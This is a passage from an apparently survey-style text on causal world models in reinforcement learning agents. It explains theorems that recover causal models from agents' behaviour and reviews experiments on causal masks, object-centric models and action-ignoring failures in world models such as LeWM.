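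### How a change of decision reveals a probability

A simplified version of another of Richens and Everitt's examples shows how the proof works. A doctor decides whether to give patients a painkiller, which is worth 3 points to a patient with disease Y and −1 point to anyone else. An observer knows these values and can see the doctor's decisions, but cannot test anyone for Y. The observer wants to find p, the share of patients who would have Y if a treatment cured everyone of another disease, X.

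After treatment A, which cures only X, the painkiller is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average. After treatment B, which cures both diseases, it is worth −1 point, so the doctor withholds it. The observer now tells the doctor that each patient received A with probability q and B otherwise. The painkiller's average value becomes

q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

and the best decision changes at q = 1/(4p). If the doctor starts to give the painkiller at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.4. The doctor has revealed the frequency of a disease that nobody measured, without stating any probability.

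To find out whether X causes Y, the observer repeats the procedure for a population in which everyone has X. If the decision now changes at q = 0.3125, the share with Y is 0.8, so X makes Y more common. If the share had stayed at 0.4, X would have no effect on Y, except in finely tuned cases. In the proof for more variables, the observer holds all but a few of them fixed at a time. The observer starts with the direct causes of the reward, finding their probabilities from the reward function, and then works backwards to their causes.

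The observer can still estimate p if the doctor is imperfect. A doctor who may lose up to 0.1 points per patient could change decision at any q between 0.5625 and 0.6875, so the observer would put p between 0.36 and 0.44. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the agent's regret when the regret is small. The recovered graph may then lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes and for any reward that depends on the model's variables.

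The method was tested on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a choice between two decisions. The simulated agents picked at random whenever the worse decision stayed within a regret limit. With the limit at 30% of the difference in average reward between the two decisions, the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The test confirms that imperfect decisions can reveal a causal model. It provides no evidence that training produces agents this adaptable, because the agents' decisions were computed from the environments' true probabilities.

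The theorem also does not explain how the agent got its knowledge. Richens and Everitt stress that if the training data and the agent's other assumptions do not identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot adapt in this way. The limits on causal inference therefore limit adaptation too. For example, if the drug was given mainly to rich patients and the records omit wealth, the records are consistent with the drug being either harmful or helpful, so no training method can guarantee the right policy from those records alone.

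### Reaching goals that take several steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. In their setting, the agent's actions do affect the environment, which has finitely many states and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a list of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. Each subgoal requires some state or action to occur now, at the next step or eventually, and the goal's depth is the length of its longest list. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of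 at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1 if the agent always achieves the best possible success rate (δ = 0) on goals up to depth n = 51. The bound is the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of that rate (δ = 0.9), if it does so up to depth 501. So even an agent that fails often must have learned a good deal if it maintains this rate on very long goals. The bound is less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01, with δ = 0 and n = 51, it is about 0.02, which is twice the probability.

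To extract the model, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals that work as bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 30% of the time. It meets its goal if it raises its left arm first and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it raises its right arm first and the door then opens more than k times. The robot has to push ten times either way and cannot influence how often the door opens, so its first movement shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

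With k = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so the robot's best choice is to raise its right arm. With k = 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so its best choice is to raise its left arm. The observer sees the robot switch arms at three openings in ten and estimates that the door opens about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. An agent with some regret may switch arms slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

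Twenty-five pushes correspond to a depth of 51, because each push requires two subgoals and the first movement adds one. A perfect agent changes its bet at the median number of openings, which differs from the average by at most one, so its error is at most 1/25, or 0.04. The general bound of 0.1 is looser because it also covers imperfect agents.

The result does not hold for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state without its policy implying any bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If two buttons open a door equally often, pressing either one is optimal whether they work 5% or 95% of the time. The agent with ten switches had a similar gap in its knowledge because it had only one task.

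### The test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still worked, and with a maximum depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

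Longer goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the agents with the most training, the error was 0.066 at a depth setting of 10, 0.032 at 100 and 0.031 at 600. The last two figures are about what one would expect if the method was recovering the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, each of the 100 state-action pairs is tried roughly 100 times, which is enough to estimate a probability of 0.2 with an average error of about 0.03.

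The agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its random steps and planned with them, although the extraction method used only the resulting policy. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. Testing whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire an implicit one would require an experiment on such agents.

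### New goals and new environments

An agent that can reach new goals in a fixed environment may know less than one that can adapt when the environment changes. Suppose that one step after a robot presses a button, there is an 80% chance that a valve is open and a light is on, and a 20% chance that the valve is closed and the light is off. The robot needs only these probabilities to plan for an open valve, a lit light or both, but it can't tell from them whether the open valve turns on the light or a light sensor opens the valve.

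Suppose a technician now disconnects the light. The button still opens the valve 80% of the time if the valve was controlling the light, but never opens it if the light was controlling the valve. A robot that has learned only the transition function cannot tell which will happen, even if someone tells it that the light is disconnected. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

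The two theorems therefore support different meanings of "causal world model". Competence at many goals implies that the agent can accurately predict the effects of its own actions. To infer a causal graph over the variables inside the state, we need the agent to be competent under many changes.

| What the agent does well | What its policy determines | What its policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
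| Immediate goals in one environment | Which action is best for each goal | Every transition probability |
| Goals with many steps in one environment | The effects of its own actions | Causal direction between variables at the same moment |
| One task, under every known change to the environment | The causal graph and probabilities of everything that influences the reward | Variables that do not influence the reward |

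None of these kinds of competence is enough to answer counterfactual questions in general. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even a perfect transition function does not determine what would have happened to the same case under another action. For example, the two versions of the drug model give the same predictions for every intervention but different answers about how a patient who took the drug would have fared without it.

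### Decisions that affect the environment, chance and hidden states

Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, because they had excluded such decisions mainly to simplify the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended it to sequences of such decisions, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026). This brings the theorem much closer to reinforcement learning, in which actions usually earn reward by changing the state.

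*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result about goals to agents that act partly at random. On an either-or goal, an agent that bets by coin flip succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent without learning its environment, and its bets reveal nothing about that environment. The extension therefore requires a failure rate below 50%, and its error bound is weaker. For a transition with probability 0.5, perfect competence and 25 attempts, the error is at most about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic agent.

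Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The robot can bet either that the door will open on the first push or that it will stay shut for s pushes. If the door has a 30% chance of opening on each push, it has a 34% chance of staying shut for three pushes and a 24% chance of staying shut for four. A perfect agent therefore changes its bet between s = 3 and s = 4, from which an observer can infer that the door's chance of opening is between 28% and 32%. Each goal offers a choice between only two sequences of events, whereas the original goals include every possible order of successes and failures.

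The same paper extends the bound for random agents to environments that the agent sees only in part. The bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline and an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. The agent needs knowledge only for its first bet, which is about the true states, so it may reach its goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes, and that it might fail if delay were penalized. Real agents usually have to work with observations and deadlines, so this version of the theorem has limited relevance to them.

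Nayebi deals with partial observability by describing the agent's knowledge as predictions of future observations. Each test pairs a sequence of actions with an event that may follow, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen. An agent bets the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance, so the probabilities can't be recovered from these bets alone. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between the event and a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the event to a 65% lottery but prefers a 75% lottery to the event, it treats the event's probability as between 65% and 75%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

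This version also relaxes the competence requirement: the agent's regret has to be low only on average over the test goals, and the agent may randomize its actions. For fully observed environments, one form of the bound limits the average error to about 1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄, plus a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of attempts and δ̄ is the average regret. Nayebi explicitly requires that the agent's choice of an action amount to an intervention for the recovered model to be called causal. Any difference between choosing an action and intervening adds to the error.

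Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) approach the question through information theory. Nayebi groups their analysis with others that recover a model explicitly in fully observed environments.

### What an agent has to remember

In the theorems about changed environments, the agent is told what has changed. In practice an agent often has to find this out and remember it. Nayebi proves that forgetting can make some regret unavoidable. Suppose an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another, and both histories end with the same observation. An agent that stores both as the same memory has to bet the same way after each. Averaged over the two histories, it is right half the time, when it could be right 90% of the time. An agent with low regret therefore can't merge histories that call for opposite, confident predictions.

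Yamin and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that is placed in one of several environments without being told directly which one. If two environments require different actions in the same state, the agent's memory at that state must differ between them. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. The agent always reaches the junction, and a wrong turn there reduces its discounted return by 0.8. If the agent loses at most 0.08 on average in each building, it takes the wrong turn at most 10% of the time. The distributions of its memory at the junction in the two buildings must then have a total variation distance of at least 0.8, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

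This requires the agent to remember only one bit about the buildings, "left" or "right". To recover the transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the agent's memory is enough to predict its success at a rich set of probing goals that each depend on what happens at the next step. That assumption is close to the conclusion, because an agent that can predict its success at every such probe already has most of a transition model.

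### From the theorems to real agents

A policy can contain the information in a causal model without storing anything that looks like one. The doctor's behaviour could come from a single rule, "give the painkiller if q is above 0.625". The observer can calculate the frequency of disease Y from this rule only because they also know what the painkiller is worth to each kind of patient. A lookup table with the right first move for every goal would also satisfy the theorem about goals. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

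The observer also supplies part of the structure. Richens and Everitt's method starts from a list of the environment's variables and a known reward function. The method for goals starts from a list of states, and the agent must understand goals stated in terms of them. Even with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to check, and each requires several bets. Nobody has a suitable list of states for a robot with camera images. Richens and colleagues leave methods that scale better to future work.

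The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need internal models, because an agent can consult the world itself. Richens and colleagues reply that an agent cannot become competent at many multi-step goals without learning how its environment works. They see this as a reason to build agents with explicit models, since the agent has to learn a model anyway. The premise is right for agents that meet the theorem's conditions, but it is an equally good reason to train for competence directly and let an implicit model form. The theorem applies to every architecture, so it cannot show which of them learns fastest or most reliably.

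A more practical objection is that real agents do well on only some goals and meet a small fraction of the possible changes to their environment. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that copes with fewer changes should still have some of the causal graph, but they don't prove this. The test with 20 states and 5 actions supports a similar reply for agents that fail on some goals, and Nayebi's proof for average regret makes that reply rigorous. But the proof averages over specially designed tests that cover the whole environment. An agent with a high average score on ordinary tasks, such as household chores, might never have faced a goal that depended on a particular transition, and we could then learn nothing about that transition from its score. Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

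Conversely, an agent might know its environment well but plan badly, in which case its behaviour would reveal less than it knows. Richens and colleagues suggest that researchers might find this hidden knowledge by examining the agent's internal activations. They also show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. This could help researchers discover an agent's mistaken beliefs before it acts on them.

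For someone building agents, the contrapositives of these theorems are the most useful. An agent with a wrong estimate of a transition will do badly on some goals, and an agent that has the wrong causal direction between two variables that influence its reward will fail to adapt to some changes. Confounded recordings can cause both kinds of error. Richens and colleagues list confounding, limited data and the complexity of the real world among the obstacles to learning an accurate model. They expect that an agent will have to keep learning from its own actions after training if these obstacles are too great.

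## Experiments that build a causal graph into a world model

According to the theorems on changed environments, an agent that adapts to enough changes has causal knowledge, whether or not anyone built it in, but they do not show whether building it in helps. One way to test this is to train two world models on the same data, one with a causal graph over the state variables and one without, and compare them.

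Suppose a robot works in a room with two doors and a wall clock. An ordinary "dense" model predicts each variable's next value from the action and the whole current state. If the robot happened to open door A mostly in the morning, the model may give the clock some weight when it predicts door A, and then make mistakes at an hour it has not seen. A model with a graph makes a separate prediction for each variable:

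P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ P(s′_j | parents of s′_j)

The parents of s′_j are the variables with arrows pointing to it, which may include the action. Door A's parents are its own angle and the action, so the clock cannot affect the prediction.

Researchers choose each variable's parents in the causal graph in several ways. Some use statistical tests of whether one variable helps to predict another. Others train a mask, a set of weights that can switch inputs off, and penalise it for letting many inputs through. Others restrict which parts of the state a network's attention mechanism can combine. If the input is a camera image, a program first has to divide it into "slots" that each represent one object.

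### Causal dynamics learning

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, use one statistical test for each possible arrow. Their method, causal dynamics learning (CDL), compares a prediction of variable j from everything with a prediction from everything except variable i:

score(i → j) = E[log P(s′_j | s, a) − log P(s′_j | s without s_i, a)]

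This score is the conditional mutual information, and CDL draws an arrow if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a switch takes a random position at every step and a light follows it one step later. The model predicts the light's state with probability 1 when it is given the switch's position and 0.5 when it isn't. The switch therefore scores log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the clock would score 0.

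CDL trains one network for each predicted variable, because training one for every pair of variables would take too much computation. The network turns the action and each current variable into its own list of numbers, takes the largest number at each position across the lists, and predicts from the result. To leave a variable out, CDL sets its numbers to minus infinity so that they are never the largest. CDL trains each network with all inputs, with one input missing, and with only the parents found so far.

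Wang (2026), in *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*, proves that one test per arrow is enough under certain assumptions. The main ones are that the learner sees the full state, already divided into variables, and that no variable affects another at the same moment. The test may still miss arrows from variables that carry duplicate information. For example, if the state includes both a robot's joint angles and its hand position, removing either one does not make predictions worse, so neither arrow may be detected.

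CDL also uses the graph to simplify planning. It keeps the variables that the agent can influence and those that affect them, and drops the rest, such as the clock.

Wang describes tests in two simulated settings. In a "chemistry" task, an action recolours one of ten objects, and the change spreads to other objects through a network unknown to the learner. The task has three versions, each with a different network. In the second setting, a robot arm works at a table with three cubes and three irrelevant moving markers.

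| Task | True arrows that CDL found | CDL's arrows that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, collider network | 100% | 100% |
| Chemistry, chain network | 99.2% | 100% |
| Chemistry, full network | 91.7% | 96.8% |
| Robot arm | 61.2% | 98.0% |

In the robot task, CDL missed nearly two-fifths of the arrows in the true causal graph. These figures also depend on a threshold that Wang chose to best match the true graph, which would not be possible in an environment whose true graph is unknown.

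On familiar states, all the models predicted about equally well. On unfamiliar ones, the accuracy of dense models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex tasks, while CDL's hardly changed. One of the dense models had the same architecture as CDL but no masks, so extra capacity does not explain the difference. The test made states unfamiliar by changing only the objects' positions in the chemistry task and the markers in the robot task, and it scored predictions of other variables. If a model has the right graph, its predictions of those variables do not depend on what was changed. The test therefore shows that masks protect against changes in irrelevant variables, but not that they help when relevant variables take new values.

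CDL also needed less experience than the dense models to learn to pick up and stack cubes. Its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks of matching colours and reaching a position.

A follow-up, *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), addresses two flaws in how CDL selects variables. A car cannot influence a traffic light, so CDL could drop the light from the state even though the car has to obey it. CDL also keeps every variable the agent can control, although most tasks involve only a few of them. The newer method learns which variables affect the reward and keeps only those and their causes.

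### Sparsity and graphs that change with the state

CDL averages its score over all the data, so an influence that appears only rarely may fall below the threshold. For example, a hand moves a computer mouse only while holding it. A single graph for the whole task must either include the arrow from hand to mouse at all times or leave it out.

Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, in *Dynamic Sparsity*, measured how often such influences appear and disappear. They used eight standard simulated control tasks, in which robots run, swim, balance a pole or spin an object. The simulator can calculate exactly how a tiny change in each variable's current value would alter each variable's next value. If the result for a pair of variables is zero throughout the data, the graph for the whole task may lack an arrow from the first to the second.

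In four of the tasks, between 5% and 19% of influences were always absent, and in the other four none were. The counts in the first four are what one would expect if each coordinate of a robot's position affected no other variable. The two running robots each have 18 state variables, including one for horizontal position, and 17 influences were always absent. The swimmer has 16 variables, including two position coordinates, and 30 influences (2 × 15) were always absent. These graphs would therefore encode little more than the fact that a robot moves the same way wherever it is.

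Local sparsity was much more common. In a task where a robotic finger turns an object, some influences were absent on 85% of steps. When the finger pushed the object, every variable affected every other, but about half of these influences vanished when the finger and object were apart.

The sample of tasks favours dense graphs, because most of the tasks involve a single body whose joints all affect one another. A room with doors and a clock would have a sparser graph. But Pandaram and colleagues point out that earlier evidence for sparse graphs came mostly from artificial environments with known graphs, such as tables with objects that cannot move.

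Ordinary neural networks trained on the same tasks made predictions that depended on far more variables than the true dynamics did. Extra training signals from the true influences made the networks sparser but did not significantly improve their predictions of the next state. A penalty that pushed all influences towards zero made the predictions worse.

Several successors to CDL let the graph vary with the state. According to Pandaram and colleagues' review, Hwang and colleagues (2024) sort situations into a limited number of types and learn a graph for each, while Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) use an attention mechanism that can switch off connections completely at each step. Others infer the current graph from how strongly a trained model's outputs respond to each input, a method similar to the one used in the measurement on the simulator. Researchers can use such graphs to create new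 training data. For example, if a robot and a ball are not touching, a program can combine the robot's motion from one recording with the ball's from another.

### A graph learned from several agents' behaviour

The clearest comparison of masked and unmasked models comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who trained both kinds on the same multi-agent recordings with networks of the same size. As described earlier, random actions in the data improved the models, but a better graph did not. The unmasked models support this, since their errors tracked the quality of the learned graph as closely as the masked models' errors did, even though the unmasked models never used the graph.

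The form of the mask may partly explain this result. Each possible arrow gets a weight of about α/(α + p), where p is the p-value from an independence test and α is 0.005. A p-value of 0.0001 gives a weight of 0.98, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.01. But the network applies only one weight per input, the highest among that input's arrows, so an input that matters for any prediction stays available for all of them. In a task where two agents open doors, the mask left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open, so it could remove little.

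The mask did make a difference in some changed versions of the door task:

| Change after training | Masked model's error ÷ unmasked model's error |
|---|---|
| Stretched room, agents see only part of it | 0.53 |
| Agents that leave by one edge re-enter at the opposite edge | 1.03 |
| Rotated room | No significant difference |
| Open and closed doors swapped (error for the agents only) | 0.007 |

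After the doors were swapped, every model predicted the doors badly. The masked model still predicted the agents well, because the mask kept the misleading door signal out of those predictions. However, when the agents could see the whole stretched room, the mask removed useful information and made predictions worse.

In a separate experiment with noughts and crosses, each square of the board had its own network and its own mask specifying which inputs that network could use, as in CDL. With a million games of training data, masks with the same number of arrows in random places produced errors 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as the true mask did. Masks learned from data that included random moves worked about as well as the true one.

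The researchers then changed the rules so that O moved first. X had started every training game, so you could always tell from the pieces on the board whose turn it was, even when the moves were random. The unmasked model had learned to rely on this link, and its imagined games soon became impossible. The masked model's imagined games stayed almost entirely correct. But when the researchers changed the rules so that pieces fell to the bottom of the board, all the models failed alike. A graph specifies which variables matter but not the rule that connects them, so it cannot help when that rule changes.

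### Object slots and causal attention

Camera images do not come with a list of variables. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that learns to split each image into object slots and then predicts how the slots will change. The paper compares STICA with DreamerV3, a widely used agent that represents the whole scene in a single compressed state and trains its policy on sequences generated by its world model.

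STICA's causal part is in the networks that choose actions and estimate values, not in the model of the environment. For each slot k, a small network estimates a probability p_k that the object matters for the decision. The attention that the decision pays to that slot is then multiplied by p_k. Attention between slots i and j is multiplied by

p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

so that relevant objects mainly combine with relevant ones. Nishimoto and Matsubara state that they use "causality" to mean dependency between these parts of the input, not causal inference.

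STICA was tested on eight tasks in which a simulated robot with a first-person camera reaches targets or presses buttons among obstacles. DreamerV3 scored higher on the simplest task, 19.1 to 13.6, and the two tied on another. STICA scored higher on the other six, including one button task where it scored 11.5 to DreamerV3's 4.0. STICA's eight scores average 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3. (The paper reports 11.9, which does not match its own scores.) STICA also learned faster on most tasks. All results are averages of three runs.

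This comparison tests ordinary performance and sample efficiency, and the two agents differ in many ways besides the causal attention. A further experiment on two button tasks separates some of these differences. The object-based world model alone improved the results only slightly. Using Transformer networks that work with objects for decisions helped noticeably, and adding the causal attention brought another substantial gain, so object slots do not explain the whole advantage. The evidence suggests that the causal attention helps the agent concentrate on relevant objects, but it does not show that a causal graph improves the world model's predictions.

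An agent can also score well with a poor world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduced five agents that play Pong well, froze their world models and let a separately trained player control the game inside them. In these rollouts, the models simulated the game poorly, with prominent errors involving the ball. An agent's original policy is learned alongside its model, so the two can work well together even if the model would mislead another player.

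### A causal layer for existing models

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal layer to existing world models. The layer converts the model's internal state into variables linked by a learned graph without loops, then converts it back before the model predicts the next step. During training, the layer can also learn from the simulator's true state, which ties its variables to physical quantities such as position.

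The main test changes a variable in a simulated scene, such as an object's velocity, and runs the simulator forward to obtain the new result. The model then has to pick this result from a set of candidate futures. The experiments covered eight base models in each of four settings. Adding the layer improved the score in 21 of the 32 cases, lowered it in ten and left it unchanged in one. The largest gains came in a simulation of three bodies attracting one another through gravity, where one model's success rate rose from 11% to 41%.

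Some models lost much of their ordinary accuracy with the layer. One model of the chemistry task identified the next state 99.5% of the time without the layer and 16.0% of the time with it. By default, each comparison used a single random seed.

The layer comes with a new three-stage training procedure, which could itself account for a gain. Ding and colleagues tested this for one model of the gravity task:

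| Version | Correct next state, no change | Correct result after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 11.5% |
| Full method | 91.0% | 31.0% |
| Full method without the causal layer | 80.0% | 27.7% |
| Full method without learning from the true state | 9.0% | 26.7% |

The success rate after a change rose by 19.5 percentage points with the causal layer and by 16.2 without it, so most of the improvement in this case came from the rest of the training procedure. The layer's clearest contribution was preserving ordinary accuracy.

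### Rules for video games

A causal graph can also be written as readable rules. COMET, the method in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), searches a game's memory for values that determine how objects move, and fits an equation to each. Using one episode of about 8,000 steps played by a person, COMET correctly found the values that store the ball's horizontal and vertical speed in Pong, and the conditions under which two of the cars move in Freeway, a game about crossing a road.

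The equation-fitting program also made mistakes that the recording could not correct. For the opponent's paddle in Pong, it selected a rule that was too simple. The paper suggests changing the ball's speed to see whether the paddle's rule changes, or asking a language model which rule is more sensible. These results concern the accuracy of the rules, not the performance of an agent. They also avoid hidden confounding because, although a person chose the moves, the memory holds essentially everything that determines what happens next.

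*PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs into a world model, using a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. Its tests include a modified version of Pong with three balls and three opponents. A model-free agent that first practised inside the world model needed 200,000 steps in the real environment to beat random play, compared with a million without that practice. Any sufficiently accurate simulator could provide this gain in sample efficiency, with or without a causal graph.

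### Causal behaviour without a built-in graph

An agent can also learn to use causal information without a graph or even a world model. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on many small problems, each with a different causal graph over a few variables. The network received information about each new problem for several steps. The researchers then intervened on one variable, and the network had to choose the other variable with the highest value.

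The trained network could solve problems with graphs that were not in its training data, without further changes to its weights. Networks given the results of interventions did better than those given only observations, especially when a hidden variable influenced several visible ones. Networks that chose their own interventions did better still. The researchers supplied no graph, but they trained the networks on thousands of related problems in which causal reasoning helped.

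These networks, like the imitators that Lampinen and colleagues trained in 2023, learned a procedure for finding out what causes what, whereas a fixed mask stores the causal graph of one environment. Both studies show that agents can learn this behaviour without a built-in graph. They do not show how much experience a graph would save, because neither compared its agents with an otherwise identical agent that had the right graph built in.

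### Masks and hidden confounders

Almost all of these comparisons test whether a graph helps a model generalise. Most use small worlds with clean variables, and usually either the agents collect the data themselves or the recordings contain everything relevant. These comparisons therefore provide little evidence about confounding, and there is reason to expect that masks would not help with it.

In the example of the shop whose manager knows which days are unusual, today's stock and today's order both affect tomorrow's stock, so the correct mask keeps both inputs. A masked model trained on the manager's log would therefore make the same errors as a dense one.

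The independence test can also produce false arrows. Suppose orders had no effect on tomorrow's stock, which depended only on the hidden variable that also guides the manager. Given today's stock, the manager's order would reveal that variable and so predict tomorrow's stock perfectly. CDL would then add an arrow from the order to tomorrow's stock. Wang's proof rules out hidden common causes of two state variables, but it relies on each variable influencing its own next value, which need not be true of an action. This does not matter in CDL's own experiments, because the program chooses the actions.

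A graph could help if it included the two-headed arrow between order and stock, because a program could then determine that the order's effect can't be worked out from the log. Ghosh and colleagues considered a discovery method that can mark such hidden links but chose one that can't, partly because their mask needs every arrow in the graph to have a definite direction.

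## Tests of whether world models respond correctly to actions

The most capable agents that plan or practise inside a learned model do so without a causal graph. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It learned a world model from the recordings and then practised only inside that model. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and obtained a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recordings alone. The model also responded sensibly to a human player, who completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it. With action labels for only 100 hours of video, the model's predictions were 85% to 100% as good as with all the labels, depending on the measure of image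 similarity.

V-JEPA 2, by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings of a human-controlled robot arm. It planned movements for arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%.

V-JEPA 2's encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and its predictor estimates the next latent state, rather than the next image, from z and an action. To reach a goal given as an image, the planner draws a few hundred random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal image's latent state, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a much smaller model from 2026, works in the same way, and many researchers have used it to study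 how this approach fails.

### How a model can learn to ignore the action

A model can predict recordings perfectly and still be useless for planning if the demonstrators were too predictable. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, prove this for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, a = π(s). If the true dynamics are s′ = T(s, a), every recorded transition has the form s′ = T(s, π(s)). The predictor

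T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

therefore makes no errors on the recordings, although its output does not depend on a at all. For example, suppose every recording shows a cart that moves one metre to the right at each step. The rule "add one metre" fits perfectly. If a planner asks what happens when the cart moves left, the model predicts a move to the right. Every plan gets the same score, so the planner has no basis for choosing.

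A little variety rules out this predictor in principle but may have little influence on training. If the cart moves left on 1% of steps, the best prediction that ignores the action is a move of 0.98 metres to the right. Its average squared error is about 0.04, which can easily go unnoticed among a model's other errors. If the cart moves left half the time, the error is 1.

Testing a world model with actions the demonstrator would not choose in the same state can reveal that the model ignores actions, but testing it on more recordings of the same demonstrator cannot. If two actions lead to different results from the same state, a model that ignores the action must be wrong about at least one of them. Nam and colleagues therefore built eight new tasks from four standard simulated ones. Each position and action in the new tasks also occurs in the original recordings, but many of the combinations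 are rare or absent. In Push-T, one of the original tasks, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block onto a target, so the demonstrators nearly always head for the block when they are far from it. In the new task Avoid-T, the pusher has to reach a corner without touching the block.

The researchers trained five image-based models on the original tasks only, along with three models that received the true positions of all the objects instead of images. These are some of the planning success rates, in per cent:

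| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Insert a peg | Pull the peg out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 84.7 | 27.3 | 26.7 | 6.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 11.3 |
| Transformer given true positions | 92.7 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 16.7 |

The transformer given true positions learned from the same Avoid-T demonstrations as LeWM and succeeded every time, so the recordings contained enough variety for a model to learn how the pusher moves. LeWM's failure must therefore have something to do with how it handles images, although Nam and colleagues present it as an example of a model learning the demonstrators' habits instead of the effects of actions. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026), in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, found a likely reason. When they tried to read the pusher's position from the latent states of their own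 LeWM models, the typical error was 20 to 22 pixels, and AnyGoal counts an attempt as successful only if the combined error is below 20. The typical error was 3 to 6 pixels for models trained to preserve information about actions. These include the Sensorimotor World Model, which did not fail on Avoid-T.

Tasks that involve contact give better evidence of a failure to learn the effects of actions. Even with true positions, the transformer's success rate fell from 74.0% to 16.7% when it had to pull the peg out. Pulling may also be harder to plan, but the model's prediction error was more than 50 times as large as on the original task. Changing the goal did not always cause a failure, since DINO-WM did better when a robot hand only had to move between points (88.7%) than when it had to move a cube (60.0%).

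Nam and colleagues also show when a model could handle combinations it has not seen. While the pusher moves freely, its next position depends only on its current position and the action. A model that uses only these two inputs needs recordings of each movement from each pusher position, but not for every position of the block. A correct causal graph would restrict the model to these inputs, though none of the models in their experiments used one. The problem is harder once the pusher touches the block, because the result then depends on the pusher, the block and the action together.

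### Missing variety and hidden confounding

A model that ignores the action and a model that learned from confounded data fail for different reasons. If the demonstrators almost never took action a in state s, the recordings contain almost no information about its result. This is a lack of positivity, as in the clinic that chose treatments by age. With a hidden confounder, every action may be common in every recorded state, and the model may learn p(s′ | s, a) perfectly. Its predictions are still wrong for planning, which requires p(s′ | s, do(a)), a different distribution.

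A model trained on footage of the driver who watches an unrecorded tail light would misjudge both actions, even if the training data included rewards. The driver accelerates half the time in every recorded situation, so the error does not come from a lack of variety in the actions.

| | Too little variety | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the other action | Missing or rare | Recorded, but in unrepresentative cases |
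| More recordings of the same people | Help only if they sometimes act differently | Do not help |
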